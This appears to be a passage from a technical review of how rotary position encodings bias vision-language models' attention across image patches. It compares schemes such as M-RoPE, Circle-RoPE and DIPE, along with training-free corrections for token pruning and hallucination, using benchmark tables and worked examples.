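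Suppose a text token is at (20, 20, 20), and two patches on opposite sides of a circle of radius 10 are at (−7.07, 7.07, 0) and (7.07, −7.07, 0). Both patches are 36.06 from the text token in a straight line, but along the first coordinate, the first is 27.07 steps away and the second is 12.93. If the fastest pair rotates according to this coordinate, at one radian per step, the cosine of its angle is −0.36 for the first patch and 0.93 for the second.

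If the block of fast pairs uses the first coordinate and the next block uses the second, the strongly matching head gives the second patch about 24 per cent more weight than the first. Under M-RoPE with the same base, the difference between the top and bottom of the 24 by 24 grid is 5 per cent. M-RoPE gives all patches the same index in its fastest pairs, while the circle spreads them along all three coordinates. An encoding can therefore have a PTD of 0 and still have a larger positional preference than M-RoPE.

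On the circle, two neighbouring patches may also be farther apart than two patches that don't touch, and a patch's distance from the centre of the picture no longer has its own coordinate. To compensate, Wang and colleagues alternate layers that use the circle with layers that use M-RoPE, in which text is again at different distances from different patches.

#### Results with the circle

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a million examples, once with M-RoPE and once with Circle-RoPE, and kept the vision encoder fixed. The average over five benchmarks was 57.46 with M-RoPE and 58.46 with Circle-RoPE. More than half of this gain came from AI2D, which rose by 2.58 points. Three of the other four benchmarks rose by about half a point. In a LLaVA model with half a billion parameters, the average over three benchmarks was 26.95 with patches numbered in raster order, 26.93 with M-RoPE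 and 27.36 with Circle-RoPE.

Where each patch sat on the circle mattered little. On three benchmarks, the average was 47.77 when the angle depended only on raster order and 47.97 when it depended only on direction from the centre. This small difference suggests that the layout of the patches on the circle conveyed little useful geometry. Using the circle in all layers, half of them or alternate ones also made little difference, with averages between 58.33 and 58.46. Changing the radius from 10 to one that grows with the picture lowered the three-benchmark average to 46.29, below the original model's 46.85 before any extra training.

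They also checked whether the model's attention matched the relevant parts of the picture. Overlap with the objects named hardly changed, from 26.15 to 26.23, but a score for ignoring irrelevant regions rose from 71.19 to 74.64. This is some evidence that attention was better directed, but it doesn't show whether attention became more even between the top and bottom of the picture.

### Different indices for different kinds of attention

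The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that each patch has one set of indices for all purposes. A model can avoid the conflict by using one set when text attends to patches and another when patches attend to one another.

#### Keeping the distance fixed as the answer grows

*Beyond Sequential Distance* presents a scheme of this kind called inter-modal Distance Invariant Position Encoding (DIPE). DIPE addresses a different problem, which the paper calls visual fading. As an answer gets longer, its new tokens are farther from the image and attend to it less.

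DIPE gives each text token two versions of its query. The version used for attending to other text has the token's ordinary index, while the version used for attending to the image has the index of the first token in that stretch of text. The image tokens keep their M-RoPE indices. DIPE calculates attention to text and to the image separately, then combines the results so that all the weights still add up to 1.

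On the 24 by 24 grid, the thousandth text token would ordinarily be (1023, 1023, 1023) steps from the top-left image token and (1023, 1000, 1000) from the bottom-right one. With DIPE, the distances stay at (24, 24, 24) and (24, 1, 1) throughout the answer, but they still differ from patch to patch.

In a model with a single index per token, DIPE could even preserve an unwanted slope. In the favourable case, the slope is much steeper for the first text token than for later ones, but with DIPE every later token would have the same slope as the first.

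The paper's main tests run Qwen2.5-3B with a SigLIP2 vision encoder on 19 benchmarks. DIPE raised average accuracy by 4.1 per cent over M-RoPE in long contexts and performed about as well as M-RoPE in short ones. That supports the claim about long texts, but according to the paper, part of the fading is unrelated to RoPE and occurs because softmax spreads attention over more tokens as the text grows.

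#### Making the distance equal for every patch

Liu and colleagues put every patch at the same distance from the text, which DIPE doesn't, by using two sets of patch indices. For attention among patches, each patch keeps its row and column. For attention from text to patches, all patches of an image get the same height and width index, equal to the image's time index. On the 24 by 24 grid, the first text token is then 24 steps from every patch along each of the time, height and width axes. RoPE can no longer bias the text's attention toward one part of the image, and the patches keep their spatial relations to each other. The causal mask still treats early and late patches differently.

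They compared the original version with three others: one without positional differences between text and patches, one without positional differences among patches, and one without either. They tested all four in existing models without retraining and in models trained for the purpose, across several sizes and variants of M-RoPE. Positional differences among patches helped with fine-grained grounding, which means linking words to exact places in the picture. Positional differences between text and patches added little benefit and sometimes made the model worse.

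This finding is the most direct answer to the objection that text needs some positional relation to the image to understand phrases such as "at the top". The model apparently gets that information from the patches themselves. The finding also explains why a shared index is a poor compromise: it removes the useful positions along with the unnecessary ones.

### Training the schemes side by side

Papers that propose a scheme usually compare it with one or two others. Huang and colleagues compared seven by training models with the same settings on the same data, about 2 million examples, and keeping the vision encoder fixed. The first two columns of results are for models built on the text model Qwen2.5-7B, and the last two are for models with the Qwen3-VL-8B architecture. "Images" is an average over 11 benchmarks, and "locating" is an average over the eight parts of the RefCOCO datasets.

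| Scheme | Images, Qwen2.5 | Locating, Qwen2.5 | Images, Qwen3-VL | Locating, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 62.17 | 73.48 | 63.35 | 70.09 |
| M-RoPE, pairs in blocks | 61.90 | 73.69 | 62.95 | 70.97 |
| VideoRoPE | 57.03 | 72.59 | 60.26 | 67.99 |
| Circle-RoPE | 60.16 | 74.96 | 63.54 | 71.20 |
| M-RoPE, one index per head | 62.92 | 74.92 | 64.63 | 73.03 |
| M-RoPE, interleaved | 63.79 | 75.85 | 64.82 | 75.46 |

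Huang and colleagues propose the last two schemes, which also include spatial-reset. The version with one index per head assigns some attention heads to time, some to height and some to width, so each index has the full range of rotation speeds.

Raster order and M-RoPE with blocks have almost the same average score, although M-RoPE greatly reduces how much patches differ in their distance from the text. This suggests that those differences don't do much harm on ordinary tasks. The two methods differ more on particular tasks. With Qwen2.5, M-RoPE scored higher than raster order on questions about charts (63.56 compared with 56.84) but lower on questions about infographics (52.96 compared with 58.85).

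Circle-RoPE scored lower than M-RoPE on images with Qwen2.5 and slightly higher with Qwen3-VL-8B. It located objects better than M-RoPE in both models, but with Qwen3-VL-4B it scored 18.84 on that task, compared with 20.77 for raster order and 23.67 for M-RoPE. The average gain that Wang and colleagues reported therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other models and data. The interleaved version scored highest on both images and object location in all three models. It would have had an advantage in the two Qwen3-VL models if they started from the released weights, which were already trained with an interleaved scheme.

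Huang and colleagues kept spatial-reset and changed only how the pairs were divided among time, height and width. Interleaving scored 75.85 on locating objects, while two divisions that gave time the slowest pairs scored 72.50 and 72.80. Giving time 48 of the 64 pairs, and height and width 8 each, lowered the score to 72.87. Height and width evidently benefit from having more pairs with a full range of speeds, even though interleaving makes the rotation between text and patches less equal. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that position among patches is the useful part.

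VideoRoPE shows a danger of making the layout symmetrical. It centres the image's height and width indices on the diagonal where the text lies, so the text is no longer beyond the image's bottom-right corner. If the image is large, some of its indices then overlap with those of the answer. With Qwen2.5, accuracy on questions about documents was 60.13, compared with 81.49 for M-RoPE, and the model sometimes repeated one character endlessly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model processing its own output as image tokens.

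Moving the whole image far from the text also makes the distances relatively similar. A difference of 23 steps is small compared with a gap of 10,000, and the smooth part of the decay curve is nearly flat at that range. Huang and colleagues widened the gap to about the size that raster order produces. Accuracy on document questions fell from 83.72 to 70.43, and the model wrote fluent text that ignored the image. Wang and colleagues also warn against large gaps, because they expect RoPE to weaken attention to the whole image.

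#### Few tests of spatial bias

Nearly all of this evidence comes from general benchmarks, which don't record where the relevant content is in the image. The main results for Circle-RoPE, DIPE and the seven-way comparison are scores on ordinary tasks, with some measurements of attention. Liu and colleagues likewise report results on multimodal understanding and grounding. Zhu, Bai and colleagues, by contrast, moved the same picture around a grid and tested models that use a shared index, M-RoPE (Qwen2.5-VL) or interleaved M-RoPE (Qwen3-VL).

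The two Qwen models in the grid experiment also differ in training data and architecture, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of interleaving on spatial bias. The models that Huang and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5 would suit this comparison better because they differ only in position encoding. Running the grid experiment on them, using composites with and without a matching picture, would show whether more equal distances make the answers more even.

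## Can the bias be corrected without retraining?

Researchers can correct a biased ranking of image patches without retraining the model, and a better ranking improves accuracy when the model must discard most of the image. There is less evidence that they can correct the attention the model uses to answer. The methods that attempt this combine the correction with other changes, so their results rarely show how much the correction contributes.

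### Discarding patches by attention

FastV saves computation by discarding image tokens after the first few layers of the language model, keeping only those that the last text token attends to most. The remaining tokens keep their position indices. If early attention favours the bottom of the image, the model loses the top altogether.

Endo and colleagues discarded three quarters of the image tokens after layer 3, which cut the computation spent on them by 68 per cent. Performance fell by less than 8 per cent on seven of their 12 benchmarks, including tests of counting, spatial relations and object hallucination. It fell by 42 per cent on TextVQA and by 86 to 91 per cent on the four benchmarks that ask the model to locate an object. Discarding only half the tokens still lowered the average localisation score by 45 per cent. Most of a photograph is usually irrelevant to the object being located,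 so discarding half the tokens should lower the score only slightly if they are ranked well.

### Ranking without the rotation

Endo and colleagues' correction leaves the model's own calculations unchanged. At the pruning layer, it computes the last text token's attention a second time without rotating the query and keys, and uses these weights only to rank the patches. They compared this with a regular grid that ignores attention and keeps every second patch in every second row. They also combined the two approaches, adding every third patch in every third row to the patches chosen by attention without RoPE.

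| Ranking | Localisation, pruned after layer 3 | Localisation, pruned after layer 8 | TextVQA, layer 3 | POPE, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 87.4 |
| Attention with RoPE (FastV) | 5.9 | 23.3 | 31.8 | 83.2 |
| Attention without RoPE | 16.7 | 27.3 | 41.6 | 85.2 |
| Regular grid | 28.0 | 30.3 | 41.4 | 85.2 |
| Without RoPE, plus grid | 27.2 | 35.6 | 46.6 | 86.0 |

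Leaving out the rotation nearly tripled the localisation score after layer 3. The gain was only 17 per cent after layer 8, where the ranking is less biased towards the bottom of the image.

After layer 3, however, the regular grid scored 11 points higher on localisation than attention without RoPE. Removing the positional slope therefore didn't make early attention a good guide to where an object is. The combination did best after layer 8, when attention had become more relevant to the question. It also kept about a third of the tokens instead of a quarter, so some of its advantage comes from the extra tokens.

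FastV's ranking after layer 3 scored 27.2 on localisation in a model whose vision encoder combines SigLIP and DINOv2, compared with 5.9 in the other model. Leaving out the rotation raised the 27.2 to 37.2. Both models use the same rotary formula, so how much it harms localisation must also depend on the queries and keys that training produces.

FEATHER, the finished method, prunes image tokens twice. It uses the combined ranking after layer 8 and only attention without RoPE after layer 16, which leaves 3.3 per cent of the tokens. Its localisation score is 39.3, more than six times FastV's, with similar savings in computation. About half of that improvement comes from pruning later, since FastV's own ranking scores 23.3 when pruning happens after layer 8.

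### Why most benchmarks miss the damage

The small losses on the other tasks don't mean that the ranking kept the right patches. The surviving tokens had picked up little information from the discarded ones, so Endo and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks don't require a detailed view of the image. When the image was removed entirely, scores fell substantially on most of them; the exceptions were VizWiz and AI2D. A benchmark can therefore require some visual information even if losing most patches has little effect on its scores.

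They found a similar contrast when they shuffled the position embeddings of the image tokens without pruning. The localisation score fell from 53.2 to 8.0, but the score on GQA, which is meant to test spatial reasoning, fell only from 63.3 to 60.3. Cui and colleagues had found that mirroring the position indices changed few answers about left and right. Locating an object may depend more on these indices than telling left from right does, although shuffling also disrupts them more than mirroring does.

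### Dividing attention by a position curve

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues correct the ranking differently. They treat each attention weight as the product of a positional bias and a part that depends on content. To recover the second part, they divide by the exponential curve they had fitted to average attention:

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\mu\,e^{\sigma i/L}}$$

Here *i* is the token's number in raster order and *L* is the number of image tokens. The constant μ scales every weight equally, so only σ affects the ranking. Their program then zeroes the attention to padding tokens.

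Suppose that only one of two patches in LLaVA-1.5 can be kept. Patch A is in row 4 and column 12, which makes it token 84, and has a weight of 0.0015. Patch B is in the same column 18 rows lower, which makes it token 516, and has a weight of 0.0024. FastV keeps B. With σ = 0.96, the value for FastV on POPE, and μ set to 1, the curve is 1.15 at A and 2.36 at B. The corrected weights are

$$\hat{a}_A = \frac{0.0015}{1.15} = 0.0013, \qquad \hat{a}_B = \frac{0.0024}{2.36} = 0.0010$$

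so the corrected ranking keeps A. To stay ahead, B would need more than 2.05 times A's original weight, because the curve rises by that factor between them.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues tested the correction on LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 128 of its 576 image tokens. They also tried dividing by the raw average at each position instead of the fitted curve, and reproduced the ranking without RoPE. The last column is an average over ten benchmarks.

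| Ranking | VQAv2 | GQA | TextVQA | POPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 78.5 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 85.9 | 63.1 |
| FastV | 73.2 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 59.6 |
| Without RoPE | 69.7 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| Divided by raw average | 72.2 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 76.7 | 59.8 |
| Divided by fitted curve | 76.0 | 58.3 | 57.7 | 77.6 | 61.7 |
| Fitted curve, padding set to zero | 76.6 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 83.1 | 62.5 |

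The full correction recovered most of what FastV had lost. It also raised the average for five other pruning methods by 0.4 to 2.4 points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gains were at most 1 point.

About half of the gain on POPE comes from handling padding. FastV's average across VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA rose from 62.0 to 64.0 with the curve alone, to 64.2 with only padding set to zero, and to 64.6 with both. Their gains therefore overlap a good deal, although the paper describes the two steps as complementary. A model that doesn't pad its images could benefit only from the curve.

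The correction also matters less when pruning happens later. On TextVQA, it added 1.3 points to FastV's score when pruning happened after layer 1 but only 0.1 when it happened after layer 16, as one would expect if the bias is mainly in the early layers.

#### Two teams, opposite results

When Zhao, Yuan and colleagues ranked image tokens without RoPE, FastV's average score fell by 1.2 points, whereas Endo and colleagues had found gains on most of their benchmarks. On VQAv2, for example, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues measured a 3.5-point drop, and Endo and colleagues a 3.2-point gain. The two studies used models with different vision encoders, and Zhao, Yuan and colleagues pruned after layer 2 instead of layer 3.

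Padding could also have contributed, because leaving out the rotation doesn't stop padding tokens from attracting attention, and they may still have taken up many of the 128 places. The fairer comparison is therefore with the fitted curve alone, which scored 61.7, compared with 58.4 for ranking without RoPE.

None of the ten benchmarks tests whether the model can locate an object, the task where removing RoPE had helped most. Running both corrections on RefCOCO, with padding removed in each case, would be a more direct test.

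### Letting patches attend forwards

Pathak and Han object that a ranking without RoPE gives up useful information about position. Their method, ASAP, keeps the rotation and relaxes the causal mask between image tokens instead. It first adds up the raw attention scores that each patch receives from all the other patches and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. A patch can then attend to a later patch *j*, but the program multiplies the weight, before normalisation, by

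$$\lambda_j = \lambda_{\max}\,\hat{s}_j$$

where *ŝ* is the rescaled total and λ-max is a setting no greater than 1. Patches with high totals become almost fully visible to earlier ones, while those with low totals stay nearly hidden. ASAP then merges similar patches and fills the freed places with patches it had previously rejected.

Relaxing the mask between patches can't directly correct the attention from the last text token. That token could already attend to every patch, so its weights in the same layer don't change. The ranking of patches can change only if it also uses the attention between patches. The rotation affects those attention scores too. If they fall with distance, patches in the middle of the raster order have an advantage, because they are on average half as far from the other patches as those at either end.

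In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 tokens kept, ASAP's relaxed mask raised FastV's TextVQA score from 53.05 to 56.28 and its MME score from 1,283 to 1,375. Merging and refilling brought the scores to 57.41 and 1,472. But Zhao, Yuan and colleagues report 56.9 and 1,442 for plain FastV with the same model and number of tokens, both higher than with the relaxed mask. The gain from the mask may therefore depend on an unusually weak FastV baseline.

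The complete ASAP method kept 97.1 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-13B's average performance with 128 tokens, compared with 93.7 per cent for FastV. DivPrune, which ignores attention and chooses patches that differ from one another, kept 96.0 per cent. On InternVL 2.5, with 340 tokens, ASAP beat FastV by only 0.7 points. Pathak and Han don't compare their ranking with one that leaves out RoPE.

### Calibrating with a blank picture

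A corrected ranking changes only which patches are kept, and the model still applies its original attention to them. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, change the attention itself while the model generates text. Their method, CAAC, first gives the model a meaningless picture, such as a black canvas, with a general question. For each attention head, it records the weight *v* that the last text token gives to every image token. Since the picture has no content, CAAC treats any unevenness in these weights as bias.

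When the model later answers a question about a real picture, CAAC adjusts each weight *a* towards what it would be without this unevenness:

$$a_i' = (1-\beta)\,a_i + \beta\,\frac{\bar{v}}{v_i}\,a_i$$

where the bar marks the average over all image tokens. (The scaling printed in the paper would turn reference weights of 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.03 each, although the text states that their total stays the same. The formula above does preserve it.) With β at 0 nothing changes, and with β at 1 the attention to the blank picture would become perfectly even. Fazli and colleagues use 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5. If one patch receives four times the average weight on the blank picture and another receives half of it, this setting reduces the ratio between them from 8 to about 2.2.

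The calibration is applied to the first 10 of the 32 layers. Applying it to all layers or setting β to 0.9 or higher often led to incoherent or broken-off answers.

CAAC also increases attention to the image as a whole when the model's confidence is low. If the most likely next token has a probability below 25 per cent, the program recalculates the prediction after multiplying the raw attention scores of all image tokens by a factor between 1.375 and 1.5. This strengthens attention only to image tokens with positive scores, since a negative score becomes more negative. About 14 per cent of generated tokens needed this additional pass.

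With both parts, CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5's long captions fell from 55.2 to 39.2, while recall stayed at about 74 per cent and the captions became about a fifth shorter. The starting value is high. Xing and colleagues measured 46.2 for the same model with greedy decoding, so the benefit could be smaller with other settings. On POPE, average accuracy rose from 82.0 to 85.1 per cent, but that baseline is close to the sampled ones that exaggerated CCA's benefit, and beam search without any correction does at least as well.

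Fazli and colleagues tested the two parts separately only on InstructBLIP, where each reduced hallucination. Like mPLUG-Owl2, InstructBLIP uses learned queries, so its image tokens don't correspond to places on a grid. The ablation therefore can't show that the top of the picture benefits, though it does show that evening out attention can help.

The bias they measured also differs from a slope towards the bottom, because it describes how concentrated the influence is among image tokens, wherever those tokens come in the sequence. On a black picture, fewer than 10 per cent of InstructBLIP's image tokens accounted for more than half of the influence on the answer.

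### Shrinking the gaps between patches

The cross-modal position calibration of Li, Zhang and colleagues shrinks the gaps between image-token indices only when text attends to the image. Attention among image patches still uses the original indices, so the calibration doesn't disturb the patches' spatial relations.

If the gaps between patch indices shrank to a quarter of their size, the hundredth text token would be 100 to 244 steps from the patches instead of 100 to 675. In the case most favourable to decay, the smooth part of the attention score would fall less than half as far across the image. But the model was not trained with such indices between text and image, so a larger change could do harm of its own.

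The calibration is one half of a method called CMAC. The other half runs a distorted version of the model alongside the original. The distorted version takes the image tokens that receive above-average attention from the text and replaces their values with the average value. CMAC then favours words to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than the distorted one does.

The full method cut the hallucination rate by a third for the late part of the image sequence and from 28 to 11 per cent for the early part. If the calibration did nothing for the late part, and the change in word choice cut both rates by the same proportion, the change in word choice would have lowered the early part's rate to about 19 per cent and the calibration would have lowered it from there to 11. Only a run with the calibration alone could confirm this.

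### Reshaping the decay

*Remember Me* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) modifies the attention scores in three steps while the model is running. The first step takes the cosine of the angle between each query and key, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and adds it to the score. This should help a distant patch that matches the question.

The added amount doesn't depend on distance, though. Two equally similar patches, one at the top of the image and one at the bottom, gain the same amount, so the ratio between their attention weights doesn't change. The step adds at most 1 to a patch's score, so it can raise a relevant patch's weight relative to an irrelevant one's by at most a factor of 2.7. In the strongly matching head of the idealised case, the scores of the nearest and farthest patches differ by almost 3.

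The second step introduces a decay of its own, to protect the model's preference for nearby tokens. It multiplies the attention by

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma_0\,c}\right)^2\right)$$

where *d* is the distance, *c* is the similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and σ₀ sets how fast the factor falls. For the most similar pairs, with *c* = 1, the factor stops at a chosen minimum at the greatest distance. If that minimum is 0.5, a pair with *c* = 0.5 gets a factor of only 0.06 at the same distance. High similarity therefore protects a distant patch from most of the new decay without cancelling what RoPE had already done.

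A third factor, which falls more slowly with distance, then restores some attention to pairs that are similar but far apart. Gao and colleagues report consistent improvements in answering questions about images. These gains don't by themselves show that the model treats the top and bottom of the image more evenly, because they could come from sharper attention to relevant tokens anywhere in the sequence.

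### Is the average attention at a position pure bias?

Dividing attention scores by a position curve treats the whole average slope as bias. If part of the slope reflects the usual layout of photographs, the correction also lowers attention to patches where relevant content usually appears.

If only half of the slope in the earlier two-patch example is positional, the appropriate σ is 0.48 instead of 0.96. Patch B then ranks above patch A if its weight is more than 1.43 times A's. Its weight is 1.6 times A's, so B is the right patch to keep, but the full correction, which uses σ = 0.96, discards it.

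Fitting σ again on attention maps of the same photographs turned upside down would separate the effect of position from that of content. The content's contribution to σ would change sign and the positional contribution would stay the same. Half the sum of the two fitted values would therefore be the positional part, and half their difference (upright minus inverted) would be the content part, provided that the model handles inverted pictures normally.

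The results on ScienceQA suggest that one curve doesn't fit every kind of picture. After the correction by Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, FastV's remaining selection bias was 0.12 on POPE but −0.47 on ScienceQA, where it kept tokens at the top 1.6 times as often as those at the bottom. Accuracy on ScienceQA rose for only one of the six pruning methods in the 7-billion-parameter model. If the average slope were a fixed property of the model, the same correction should work equally well on both datasets.

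Their comparison with the raw average also suggests that average attention is not pure bias. If it were, dividing by the exact average at each position should work at least as well as dividing by a simple exponential curve. Dividing by the average raised FastV's average score by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the curve. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to noise, but noise shrinks as the number of images grows, whereas a pattern produced by content remains. Dividing by the raw average also removes any preference for the centre, where photographers often place their subject, while dividing by the curve removes only the overall rise in attention from top to bottom.

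A blank reference picture avoids this problem because it has no subject, but blank areas attract attention sinks that might be elsewhere in a real photograph. The pattern it reveals may also be useful to the model. Fazli and colleagues found that the model's answers got worse when they removed nearly all of it, and they suggest that the differences between positions carry information the model needs. The model may also have learned to direct surplus attention to certain tokens. If so, spreading that attention over the other patches would add irrelevant content to the answer.
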